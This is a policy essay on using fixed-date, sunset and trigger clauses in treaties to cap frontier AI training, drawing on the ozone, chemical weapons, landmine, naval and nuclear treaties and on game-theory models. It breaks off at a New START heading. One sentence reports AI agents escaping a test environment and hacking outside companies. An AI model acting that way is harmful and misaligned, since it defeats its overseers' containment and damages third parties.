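# Fixed dates, expiry clauses and thresholds in treaties as a way to bind future AI governance

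## What it takes for a treaty to bind future conduct

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Many treaties require a government to act years after it signs, for example by scrapping missiles or giving up a chemical, often under leaders who took no part in the talks. Drafters can set a date when a duty begins, a date when it lapses, or a condition that triggers it. Governments have used all of these in arms control, environmental and monetary agreements. No treaty in force caps the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models, but researchers now propose using these provisions to restrain the training of models more dangerous than today's.

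### Why a sincere promise can fail

A government or company may promise restraint in good faith and later prefer to break its word. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with the example of a flood plain. The government wants nobody to build there and would rather not pay for dams. But people who want to live there expect that once the houses are built, the government will prefer to protect them. So they build, and the government then builds the dams.

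The argument has a compact mathematical form. Let $\pi_2$ be the policy chosen in the second of two periods, $x_1$ and $x_2$ what people do in each period, $X_1$ and $X_2$ the functions that describe how people respond, and $S$ the value of the outcome to society. The best plan, drawn up in advance, satisfies

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

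The last term captures how the policy people expect later affects what they do first (whether they build the houses). By the second period, $x_1$ is in the past and the term drops out, so a government that chooses again will usually choose a different policy. Kydland and Prescott stress that this happens even if the later government weighs the whole future correctly, because nothing makes it count how expectations of its choice affected people's earlier decisions.

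Suppose the leading country in AI announces that it will stop training once its models reach a stated level of danger, hoping that its rival will believe this and hold back too. Two years later the models reach that level, just as the rival catches up. The leader's goals haven't changed, but stopping now would give the rival the lead, and the promise has already had any calming effect it could have. The rival could have foreseen this at the start, so it had a reason never to slow down.

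How much a leader gives up by promising to halt depends on the size of its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival that starts six months behind and draws 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. That source shrinks as the gap closes, so the rival needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. A rival with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of any real country's position.

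The promise can also fail because the people change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a different pledge, a US commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states, but the two difficulties it describes also apply here. The first, which it calls the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that a country's intentions can change, either because new officials take over or because the current ones come to want different things, so a rival may doubt the promise even if it completely trusts the present government.

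Companies that train advanced AI models ("developers") are in a similar position. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even a company that means to put safety first cannot credibly promise to keep its standards without outside enforcement, since its shareholders may press it to cut corners. Government oversight can be just as fragile. The paper gives the example of a 2023 US order that required developers of powerful models to share safety details with the government, a duty that ended when the administration changed.

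### Three devices and four questions

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". That remark does not commit anyone to a specific action. To turn it into a commitment, drafters would have to settle what to measure, who decides when it is time to act, what happens then, and what happens if the parties make no further decision (the default rule).

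A fixed-date clause sets a calendar date on which a duty begins or by which it must be complete. A sunset clause ends a duty or a whole agreement on a named date unless the parties renew it. A trigger is a condition that, when met, starts, tightens, loosens or ends a duty.

| Device | What it measures | Who decides that the moment has come | What follows | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-date clause | The calendar | Nobody needs to | A duty begins or falls due | The duty applies unless the parties change the treaty |
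| Sunset clause | The calendar | Nobody needs to | A duty or the whole agreement lapses | The limit ends unless the parties renew it |
| Trigger | An event or a quantity | A party, a joint body or an outside verifier | A duty starts, tightens, loosens or ends | Usually, the old rule stands until someone establishes that the condition holds |

Nobody can dispute a fixed date, but it arrives whether or not the danger has. A trigger based on a condition can track the danger, but someone has to judge whether the condition has been met, and the parties may have reasons to disagree. A state that wants to keep training AI models benefits from prolonging the dispute if the trigger would tighten a limit, while a state that fears its rival benefits if the trigger would loosen one.

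*Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal aimed at developers, shows how a trigger might work. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers pause related work once notified. They then analyse the capability, put precautions in place, and resume work only when stated conditions are met. The pause continues by default, so a deadlock over whether the precautions suffice favours caution. But if there is a deadlock over whether the model failed, no pause begins, so it matters a great deal who runs the tests.

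Other triggers use a threshold, a measured level at which the trigger is met. The usual candidate for AI is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at full capacity. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a treaty that caps training compute, with the parties raising the cap in steps as conditions allow. Raising it far enough would amount to ending the agreement. Finke also points out that such a cap does not stop progress, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same compute.

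There is evidence that the default rule matters a good deal. In *Treaty Options*, Galbraith (2013) studied clauses that let states vary how far they commit themselves, and found that the framing of the option strongly affects what states do, in ways that rational choice theory does not predict. Hyvarinen summarises one of the results in *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*. When treaties let states opt in to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (the UN's court for disputes between states), only a small percentage did so, but when the court had jurisdiction unless states opted out, 80% kept it. Under the UN climate convention, which let states opt in, only the Netherlands had done so.

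Inertia would probably be weaker for AI. Accepting a court's jurisdiction requires little of a state when it signs and may never require anything, whereas a cap on training would restrict companies immediately, and powerful ones would lobby against it. Inertia should still work in the same direction, however. Under a sunset clause, supporters of the limit have to win a new decision to keep it, while a limit that runs until the parties end it puts that burden on its opponents.

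### What the law of treaties requires

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for making, keeping and leaving treaties. It covers agreements between states (Articles 1 and 2), and a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent (Article 34). A company cannot be a party to such a treaty. A treaty limit on AI training would therefore bind a developer only through the national law of a state that had joined, and a developer in a state that stayed out could continue training.

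The United States signed the Convention on 24 April 1970, according to the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), but the Senate has not given its consent and the country has never ratified it. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, says the country generally recognises the Convention as an authoritative restatement of customary international law, the rules that bind states through settled practice whether or not they have signed a treaty. In practice, the Convention's main rules therefore apply to American treaties too.

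Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Article 27 adds that a party may not use its internal law as an excuse for failing to do so. Together these rules address the type shift problem, because a new president or parliament inherits the duty. A treaty may also set the date of its own entry into force (Article 24), so drafters can choose a date some years away.

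There are several lawful ways out:

- **Article 54.** A state may leave on the terms that the treaty itself provides, which in many arms treaties include a right of withdrawal, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- **Article 56.** If a treaty has no provision on termination or withdrawal, the default is that no party may leave. There are exceptions where the parties meant to allow withdrawal or where the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and a state that relies on one must give at least twelve months' notice.
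- **Article 62.** A fundamental change of circumstances can justify leaving, but only if the parties did not foresee it, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach brought about.

Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to end or suspend it. If a treaty has more parties, any of the others may suspend its own performance if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes every party's position. A cap on AI training would probably qualify, since a single secret training run could put every other party behind.

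Finke suggests that a likely case for Article 62 would be a non-signatory state gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the signatories. That seems hard to reconcile with the article's wording, which covers only changes the parties did not foresee. Anyone negotiating an AI treaty today would have this possibility in mind, so a state could hardly claim later that nobody foresaw it. Drafters who want it to count as grounds for leaving would do better to write it into the treaty.

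Notice periods also matter more in AI governance than in most fields. Suppose a leader stops training under a treaty that has no exit clause but implies a right to leave, and gives notice the same day because an outsider is still racing. The leader may resume training after twelve months. In Gan's main example, a rival that began six months behind draws level at that point.

### Treaties and political commitments

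Governments also make political commitments, which are written promises that they do not intend to be legally binding. Breaking one may do political damage but does not breach a treaty. The UN's International Law Commission is drafting guidance on how to distinguish these commitments from treaties. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented five draft conclusions, still provisional, on behalf of the Commission's drafting committee. The test is whether the participants intended to be legally bound. A document called a memorandum of understanding must still be examined in the light of its other features. A clause declaring that an agreement is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show that the participants did not intend to be bound, though other provisions may contradict it.

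The draft conclusions do not cover private entities, so a safety pledge that developers sign among themselves is neither a treaty nor a non-binding agreement in the Commission's sense. If the pledge binds anyone, it does so under another body of law.

A state can increase what it would lose by breaking a promise if it puts the promise in a treaty. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman 2003) lists the treaty form among the tools states have for making their commitments more credible. It helps against time inconsistency only to the extent that the added loss exceeds what a state would gain by breaking its word.

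### Why no court compels a great power

Unlike a defendant in a national court, a state cannot be compelled to submit a dispute to arbitration or any other peaceful settlement without its consent. Romano (2013) quotes this principle from the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. There is also no international police force. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto its decisions, as can Russia, Britain and France.

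Finke therefore assumes that, unless the parties gain some technical means of halting one another's training, only minor material pressures would hold the great powers to an AI treaty, and they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. These incentives may be too weak. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to profit. Other governments usually punish bad faith in later dealings, but a state that expects AI to give it lasting dominance may not care much about those dealings.

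That leaves each party's interest in the agreement itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers two rival powers, where the first to defect improves its chance of winning the race but both lose the reduction in risk that the agreement gave them. Defecting becomes less attractive as that reduction in risk grows and as the head start from defecting shrinks. Gan argues on different grounds that restraint lasts only while both countries gain from it and each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

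The burdens and benefits of complying with a treaty change over time, but the parties fix its text on one day. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer observes that widespread violations become more likely once the burdens outweigh the benefits, and that flexible terms let states adjust their commitments instead. For AI, this flexibility has a drawback, because each state must also consider that its rival can use it.

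## Fixed dates on which a duty begins

A fixed-date clause takes effect without any further decision. European governments relied on this when they planned their monetary union, which was to start on 1 January 1999 even if they could not agree on a date.

A fixed date also lets companies know how long they have. A chemical firm that expects a ban in ten years can design a replacement, build a plant to make it and stop investing in the old product. Firms that expect the ban to hold will invest in the replacement, and afterwards they want governments to keep the ban, since a repeal would let competitors undercut them with the old product. This is the reverse of Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, in which people build houses because they expect the government to give in and protect them. But if firms expect governments to postpone the date, they wait, and no replacement is ready when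 the date arrives, which gives governments a good reason to postpone.

Finally, a fixed date lets outsiders see when a state is late, provided they know how much was due and how much the state has done. But a state that is visibly late does not necessarily suffer for it.

### The ozone treaty

The ozone layer shields life on Earth from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, destroy ozone, as do the halons in some fire extinguishers. A 1985 convention on the problem committed governments mainly to research, and the 1987 *Montreal Protocol* added binding limits. The protocol was set to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals had ratified it by then, so early joiners would not have to cut back alone.

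Each limit is a percentage of what a country consumed in 1986. Leaving aside amounts that a country destroys, its consumption of a group of chemicals in a given year is

$$C=\sum_i w_i\,(P_i+I_i-E_i),$$

where $P_i$, $I_i$ and $E_i$ are the amounts of chemical $i$ that it produces, imports and exports, and $w_i$ measures how much damage a kilogram of that chemical does to ozone. Because the limit applies to the total for the group, a country can start with whichever CFCs are easiest to replace. Similar limits apply to production.

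The 1987 schedule for CFCs was mild. It froze consumption from mid-1989 and then required two cuts that would have left half of it in place indefinitely. In June 1990 the parties met in London and agreed to end consumption entirely. They also agreed to review the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces their decision. At the review in Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought the end date forward by four years.

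| CFC limit, as a share of 1986 consumption | 1987 text | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | July 1993 | – | – |
| 50% | July 1998 | January 1995 | – |
| 25% | – | – | January 1994 |
| 15% | – | January 1997 | – |
| Zero | – | January 2000 | January 1996 |

The parties could change the dates this quickly because they did not have to ratify the changes. An ordinary amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification can take years. Under Article 2(9), the parties can instead "adjust" the limits on chemicals that the Protocol already covers. Expert panels first assess the science, the technology and the costs. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting, where the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote. The 1987 text required a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, and that majority had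 to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals.

The result binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after official notice, under the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. The London changes, which the parties agreed on 29 June 1990, entered into force on 7 March 1991. The Copenhagen changes followed on 22 September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Another set, which the parties adopted in December 1995, entered into force on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Each set became binding within eight to ten months of the parties' decision. A party that objects can leave the Protocol after four years, with a year's notice, but Finke found that no state has done so.

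Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could delay their cuts by ten years. To keep them supplied in the meantime, the London decision let producers elsewhere exceed their limits by 10% of their 1986 output, and by 15% once those limits reached zero. In London, the parties also set up a Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the agreed extra costs of poorer countries' switch to other chemicals.

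The treaty also put pressure on states that had not joined. Within a year of its entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the chemicals from these states, and they later extended the ban to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A state outside the treaty could escape the ban by showing that it met the same limits. Each new member shrank the market open to those outside, so staying out became more costly.

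### What made the dates hold

Another explanation for this success is that it was due mainly to cheap substitutes rather than the treaty. In March 1988, before the Protocol was in force, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. On this view, the parties brought the dates forward once they learned that doing so would cost little, and the treaty mostly recorded a change that was already under way.

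The London text supports this up to a point. The zero limit on CFCs had no exemption for essential uses, while the zero limit on halons exempted those "for which no adequate alternatives are available". Methyl bromide, a pesticide that the parties added to the treaty in 1992, is perhaps a better test. Under the same adjustment procedure, richer countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005. But farmers had no good replacement for some uses, and the United States obtained exemptions for more than a decade afterward.

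Substitutes cannot be the whole explanation, though. In 1987 many uses of CFCs had no replacement on sale on a large scale, and some of the early replacements cost more. A firm had little reason to develop a more expensive product while its competitors could keep selling the cheap one, and a common date removed that obstacle. Substitutes also don't explain why a developing country with a growing refrigerator industry would give up a cheap chemical that its factories already used. The fund and the trade ban are more plausible reasons.

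The availability of substitutes probably determined how early the dates could be set. The fund and the trade ban brought in countries that might otherwise have taken over production that others gave up. The adjustment procedure then let the parties act on good news while it was still current.

### Chemical weapons: missed dates and a surviving duty

The Chemical Weapons Convention set dates for a task that governments also understood well, and the two states with the largest stockpiles missed them by years. The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, and states that had chemical weapons had to start destroying them within two years and finish within ten. A state that expected to finish late had to request an extension before the end of the ninth year, and no extension could run past 29 April 2012, fifteen years after entry into force.

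By December 2006, four months before the first deadline, the possessor states had destroyed only a little over 16% of the chemical weapons they had declared. The parties then granted extensions, which are recorded in *Annual Chemical Weapons Convention Conference Concludes* (2006) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention and inspects the destruction. The United States and Russia received the full five years, and the Arms Control Association's *Chemical Weapons Deadlines Extended* reported at the time that both would probably need more.

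| State | Declared stock, tonnes | Final deadline | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | 29 April 2007 | July 2007 |
| South Korea | about 2,000 | 31 December 2008 | July 2008 |
| India | about 2,000 | 28 April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Russia | 39,967 | 29 April 2012 | 27 September 2017 |
| United States | about 28,000 | 29 April 2012 | 7 July 2023 |

Much of this detail comes from *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014). OPCW (2017) announced that Russia had completed destruction, and OPCW (2023) announced the same for the United States. Albania never asked for an extension. Two days before its deadline, it told the OPCW that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out.

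The large stockpiles took longer partly because burning or neutralising nerve agents is dangerous and expensive. In 2002 the G8 group of major economies promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for a programme that included destroying Russia's chemical weapons. Russia later pushed back its planned date. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Chemical Arms Deadline* reported that Paul Walker of the environmental group Global Green USA welcomed the choice of safety over speed. Some of the delay may therefore have been worthwhile.

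At the end of 2011, according to the OPCW, Russia had destroyed 60% of its most dangerous category of weapons, the United States 90% and Libya 54%. All three were going to miss a deadline that nobody had the power to extend. The OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), a decision the parties adopted on 1 December 2011, required destruction to continue "in the shortest time possible" if the deadline passed. Each late state had to name its own completion date, submit a year-by-year plan, report on progress at every regular session of the OPCW's Executive Council and host visits. The OPCW's director-general would report separately, using figures from OPCW inspectors, and all the parties would review progress every year.

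The duty survived because the convention does not make it depend on the date. Article I requires each party to destroy its chemical weapons and sets no time limit. The deadline is in Article IV, so a state that missed it breached that article but was still bound by Article I. Suspending or ending the treaty, the usual remedy for a breach, would have released Russia and the United States from the promise that the other parties wanted them to keep.

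The parties also chose not to punish anyone. Article XII of the convention lets them restrict a state's rights under the treaty or take a grave case to the United Nations, but the Executive Council did not consider these measures workable. Russia and the United States could also have vetoed any penalty in the Security Council. The decision instead recorded that the delay had nothing to do with the three states' commitment to the treaty. Iran objected and wanted the parties to recognise the delay as non-compliance, report it to the United Nations and set a short, firm period for finishing the work.

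The softer approach turned out better than Iran expected. Russia's latest target had been 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (2017), and it finished destroying its chemical weapons three years early. The United States moved its target from 2021 to 2023 and finished before 30 September 2023, the date the US Department of Defense gives as its commitment.

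But this was a fairly easy test, because both countries had already spent heavily on destroying weapons that they no longer planned to use and that were dangerous to store. Reports and visits were enough to keep them working, but we can infer little from this about how a state would behave if it wanted to keep what it had promised to give up. The deadlines also covered only what states had declared, so a missed deadline would not have exposed undeclared weapons. In 2012 OPCW inspectors examined chemical weapons that Libya had previously failed to declare, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict.

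### Landmines: extensions and exits

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, in force since 1999, gives each party ten years from the day it joins to clear its minefields. A party that cannot finish may ask the others for up to ten more years, and it can ask again when those run out. The Mine Ban Convention has no final limit like the fifteen years in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Extensions have become normal. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Article 5* page lists 63 states that have reported mined areas, 31 of which have finished clearing them, ten after an extension. Of the 32 still working, 30 have had their first deadline extended, and the other two are not due to finish until 2028. Cambodia's original deadline was 1 January 2010. In December 2025 it received a third extension, to the end of 2030, according to AKP's *Cambodia's Third Extension Request to Complete Anti-Personnel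 Mine Clearance Approved* (2025).

Clearing mines is slow and costly, and some of these states are at war or finding new mines. But the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Clear mines* argues that several extension requests would probably have been unnecessary if the work had started earlier or been more efficient. The extension clause was meant for exceptional cases, such as continuing conflict. A state that expects an extension has less reason to hurry, just as a chemical firm does when it expects governments to postpone a ban.

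Reporting at least shows which states are slow. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), from the campaign's yearly survey, lists nine states with clearance deadlines that either released no land in 2024 or did not report whether they had. Thirteen states had asked for extensions by October 2025, and all but Argentina supplied a plan covering several years. Senegal also asked for an extension in November.

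The parties' shared target of completing clearance by 2025 has slipped too. Katrin Atkins, a senior researcher for the survey, told UN News (2025) that "2030 seems to be the new 2025". At their December meeting that year, the parties spoke only of making as much progress as possible by 2029, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025).

States have done much better with stockpiled mines, which they must destroy within four years of joining, with no provision for an extension. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished, destroying more than 55 million mines, and that only Greece and Ukraine are in breach. The stricter deadline doesn't explain all of the difference, because a government can count the mines in a warehouse and blow them up, but may not know where the buried ones are. Still, the difference suggests that a date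 without an extension clause can work well when the work can be counted and done cheaply.

A state can fulfil a duty on time and later reverse what it did if it is allowed to withdraw. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Under the convention, withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the state is then in an armed conflict, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). None of the five was at war, and all were out by late February 2026. They left because they feared Russia, and none had missed a clearance or stockpile deadline. Poland now plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland, which finished destroying about a million in 2015, plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

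Ukraine, which was already at war, could not leave this way. In July 2025 it announced that it would suspend the treaty until the fighting ended. *States Parties Affirm*, from Norwegian People's Aid, reports that the other parties concluded that December that the convention does not allow suspension. Ukraine has nonetheless made and used new mines. Neither a past deadline nor a rule against leaving in wartime seems to do much to restrain a government that believes its survival is at stake.

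### Dates for a technology that nobody has built

The negotiators of all three treaties knew what they wanted to get rid of. The ozone treaty listed chemicals and set a baseline year, and OPCW inspectors could check the tonnages that states had declared. The extent of the minefields was the least certain, and many states that declared themselves finished later discovered mines they had not known about. The dates for mine clearance have also slipped most often.

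A date for a future AI capability would have no baseline. If governments agreed that from 1 January 2030 nobody may train a model that could do most of today's intellectual work by itself, they would be guessing when such a model becomes possible. The ban would come two years too late if developers can build one in 2028, and it would restrain nobody for five years if they can't until 2035. A broader limit could avoid coming too late, but it would block useful and harmless models in the meantime, and companies would press governments to postpone it.

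Finke graded several ways of deciding when to relax an AI agreement and rated a fixed time limit high on verifiability but low on accuracy, meaning how well it tracks the real risk. A fixed date for starting a limit has the same weakness. A date also doesn't determine whether a given model falls under the ban. Finke points out that nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that would withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

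The ozone negotiators also guessed, and their first schedule was too weak. They had time to correct it because, as Finke notes, ozone loss was slow and roughly linear. Finke contrasts this with AI development, which is fast and exponential. The parties' adjustments took eight to ten months to become law. A quantity that doubles every six months grows about two and a half times in eight months and more than three times in ten. A proposal also needs six months' notice, so the Montreal procedure normally takes at least a year. By then, the rival in Gan's main scenario would have caught up with a leader that had halted.

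An AI treaty could use shorter periods, but states would then have to accept being bound at short notice by votes they might lose. The great powers are unlikely to agree to that without a veto. A voting rule weighted by computing power, like the 1987 rule weighted by consumption, might well give the United States a veto.

Missing a deadline to stop AI training would also do a different kind of harm from missing one to destroy weapons. When Russia and the United States missed their deadline, the remaining weapons were kept under guard and inspectors monitored their destruction. Destroying them five or eleven years late still achieved the treaty's purpose. If a developer stops training three months late, it may already have the model that the treaty was meant to prevent, and stopping would not remove it.

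Fixed dates look more promising for work that governments can already describe, such as registering large data centres, protecting models against theft or installing equipment that lets outsiders check how chips are used. The European Union's AI Act sets dates of this general kind. Companies can plan for such duties, and others can see who is behind. Drafters would still need to cap extensions and settle in advance what happens if a party misses the final deadline. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed on what would happen if a party missed theirs only five months before it fell.

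## Expiry and sunset clauses

States also set dates on which treaty duties end. Such dates are normal, although a treaty with a sunset clause looks weaker than one that runs until the parties end it. In *The Continent of International Law*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement in the sample has a limited term, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones. This fits poorly with a common view in international relations that states make their promises credible by restricting their own future choices.

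### Why states accept an end date

Governments that sign a treaty can't know how its benefits will be divided in later years. Suppose a state expects 5 units of benefit in a treaty's first term, but events will then shift the division so that in the second term it is equally likely to gain 14 or lose 4. If the treaty continues, the state's average gain in the second term is still 5, but half the time it bears a loss. If the treaty expires after the first term, the two sides can renegotiate and restore the original split. If renegotiating uses up 1 unit of each side's benefit, the state is certain to get 4. A government that cares only about averages prefers the permanent treaty, but a cautious one will give up 1 unit to avoid the possible loss, and might not sign at all without an expiry clause.

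*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) derives the same pattern formally. It predicts that states will choose limited terms more often when they are more uncertain about the future and more averse to risk, and less often when renegotiating takes more resources. A random sample of agreements supported these predictions. The result explains when states want an end date, but not whether they comply better or worse under one. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the existing legal and institutional setting also significantly influences the choice.

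By this reasoning, a cap on AI training is well suited to an end date, because no government can predict who would gain from it in ten years.

An end date also forces a review. Any treaty can provide for review conferences, but a state that likes the current terms can attend one and refuse every change. If the treaty is about to lapse, that state has to bargain or lose the whole agreement.

### The last-round problem

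The usual way to show what an end date does to compliance is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate. Here, two states decide in each round whether to comply with a treaty or cheat. Each state's payoffs are:

| | The other state complies | The other state cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **It complies** | 3 | 0 |
| **It cheats** | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, cheating pays better whatever the other state does. Repetition can change that. Assume that each state sees what the other did before the next round starts, and that after one act of cheating both cheat forever. Let $w$ be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. Relative to the 1 it would get if both cheated, a state that complies gains 2 in every round, while a state that cheats gains 4 once and nothing afterwards. Complying is worthwhile if

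$$\frac{2}{1-w}\ \ge\ 4,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad w\ \ge\ \frac{5-3}{5-1}=0.5.$$

Now suppose both states know that the tenth round is the last. Nothing follows it, so both cheat. In the ninth round, they know that both will cheat in the tenth whatever they do, so they have no reason to comply then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the treaty fails at the start.

The prospect of renewal stops the unravelling if renewal is likely enough. Suppose the treaty comes up for renewal after every round, each state expects renewal with probability $p$, and both cheat from then on if the treaty lapses. The weight on the next round becomes $w=\delta p$, where the discount factor $\delta$ is the value today of one unit of payoff received a round later. Complying is worthwhile only if $w$ is at least 0.5, so with $\delta=0.9$, $p$ must be at least $0.5/0.9$, or about 0.56.

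Longer terms ease this condition a great deal. If each renewal lasts ten rounds, the temptation is strongest in the tenth, but a state that complies then has a chance of ten more rounds of cooperation. Let $V$ be the value of a fresh term, again relative to both cheating:

$$V=2\cdot\frac{1-0.9^{10}}{1-0.9}+0.9^{10}\,p\,V,\qquad\text{with}\qquad 0.9\,p\,V\ \ge\ 2$$

as the condition for complying in the last round. It holds once $p$ reaches about 0.16. But this relies on there always being another possible renewal. If a treaty allows only one, the second term has a certain end and unravels. Both states can foresee this, so the first term unravels too.

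The condition also becomes harder to meet as the payoff from cheating grows. If the payoff from cheating alone is 9 instead of 5, $w$ must be at least 0.75, and with one-round terms the chance of renewal must be at least 0.83. At a payoff of 21, renewal would have to be certain, and above 21 even certain renewal is not enough. The payoff from a secret training run that gave one country a lasting lead in AI might well be that high.

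Real treaties often avoid the unravelling because one of the game's assumptions doesn't hold. States usually keep dealing with each other over trade, borders and other treaties, so the last day of one agreement is not the last round of the game. Cheating near the end may also gain little, since a navy that starts a battleship six months before a limit expires has only an unfinished hull on the final day. The unravelling also depends on each government being sure that the other will reason back from the last round to the first. A government that doubts this may comply for now and see what the other side does.

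### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to limit their largest warships, and it took effect on 17 August 1923 (FCDO, 1924). With some listed exceptions, no party could start building a new capital ship (roughly, a battleship or battlecruiser) until November 1931. Tables set out, year by year, which ships each country could build and which it had to scrap. When the schedule ended in 1942, the United States and Britain would have 15 capital ships each and Japan nine.

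Under Article XXIII, the Washington Naval Treaty would remain in force until 31 December 1936 and then continue, unless a party had given notice at least two years before that date. A party could also end it later with two years' notice. In either case, one party's notice ended the treaty for all five, and they had to meet within a year to discuss what came next. The limits therefore continued by default, but any party could end them without giving a reason.

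The drafters also tried to allow for change during the treaty's term. Article XXI provided for a conference after eight years to consider new technology, and for another whenever a party thought that changed circumstances affected its naval security. Article XXII let a party at war suspend most of its duties.

Japan resented its smaller share, and on 29 December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it in 1936. According to Time, the whole world had long expected this. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a replacement that was to last until the end of 1942, with talks on a successor due to begin in late 1940. Japan did not join, and by late 1940 Britain was at war and Germany had occupied much of France.

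The two years' notice gave the parties time to prepare. Japan had begun designing the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's 35,000-ton limit, in 1934 and laid down its keel in November 1937. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty ended. The treaty did not restrict design work, so both countries could prepare without breaking its limit on building.

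Finke expects something similar under an AI agreement with a fixed end date. Developers who are confident that governments won't renew it could spend the last months preparing to train larger models. A cap on training compute would not stop them from buying chips, building data centres or collecting data. Governments could restrict these preparations too, but they would have much more to enforce. Finke adds that everyone with a stake in the outcome could concentrate their lobbying around the end date.

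### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: from 25 years to no end date

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and forbids all its other members to acquire them. It entered into force on 5 March 1970. Early American and Soviet drafts had no end date, and Italy was among the countries that objected to giving up nuclear weapons forever under an untested arrangement. Article X of the final text called for a conference after 25 years, where a majority of the parties would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods.

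The NPT's extension clause was milder than a sunset clause, because every option it listed kept the treaty in force for some time. The decision needed only a majority, so no single country could block it, whereas either party can block the renewal of a two-party treaty. On 11 May 1995 a conference of the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

The date gave countries without nuclear weapons some bargaining power. In the same package, they obtained a stronger review process and a promise to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the test ban on time, but it has not entered into force. After 1995 the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to withhold a long extension, so they had less leverage when the nuclear powers were slow to disarm. The NPT commits its members to pursue negotiations on ending the nuclear arms race. The European Council on Foreign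 Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from November 2026, still treats even small agreements between the United States, Russia and China as progress towards fulfilling that duty.

The history of the NPT supports the insurance argument. Some governments were unwilling to make the treaty permanent at the start. After 25 years, governments knew far more about how it worked and most were satisfied, so they could make it permanent.

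### New START: one extension, then nothing

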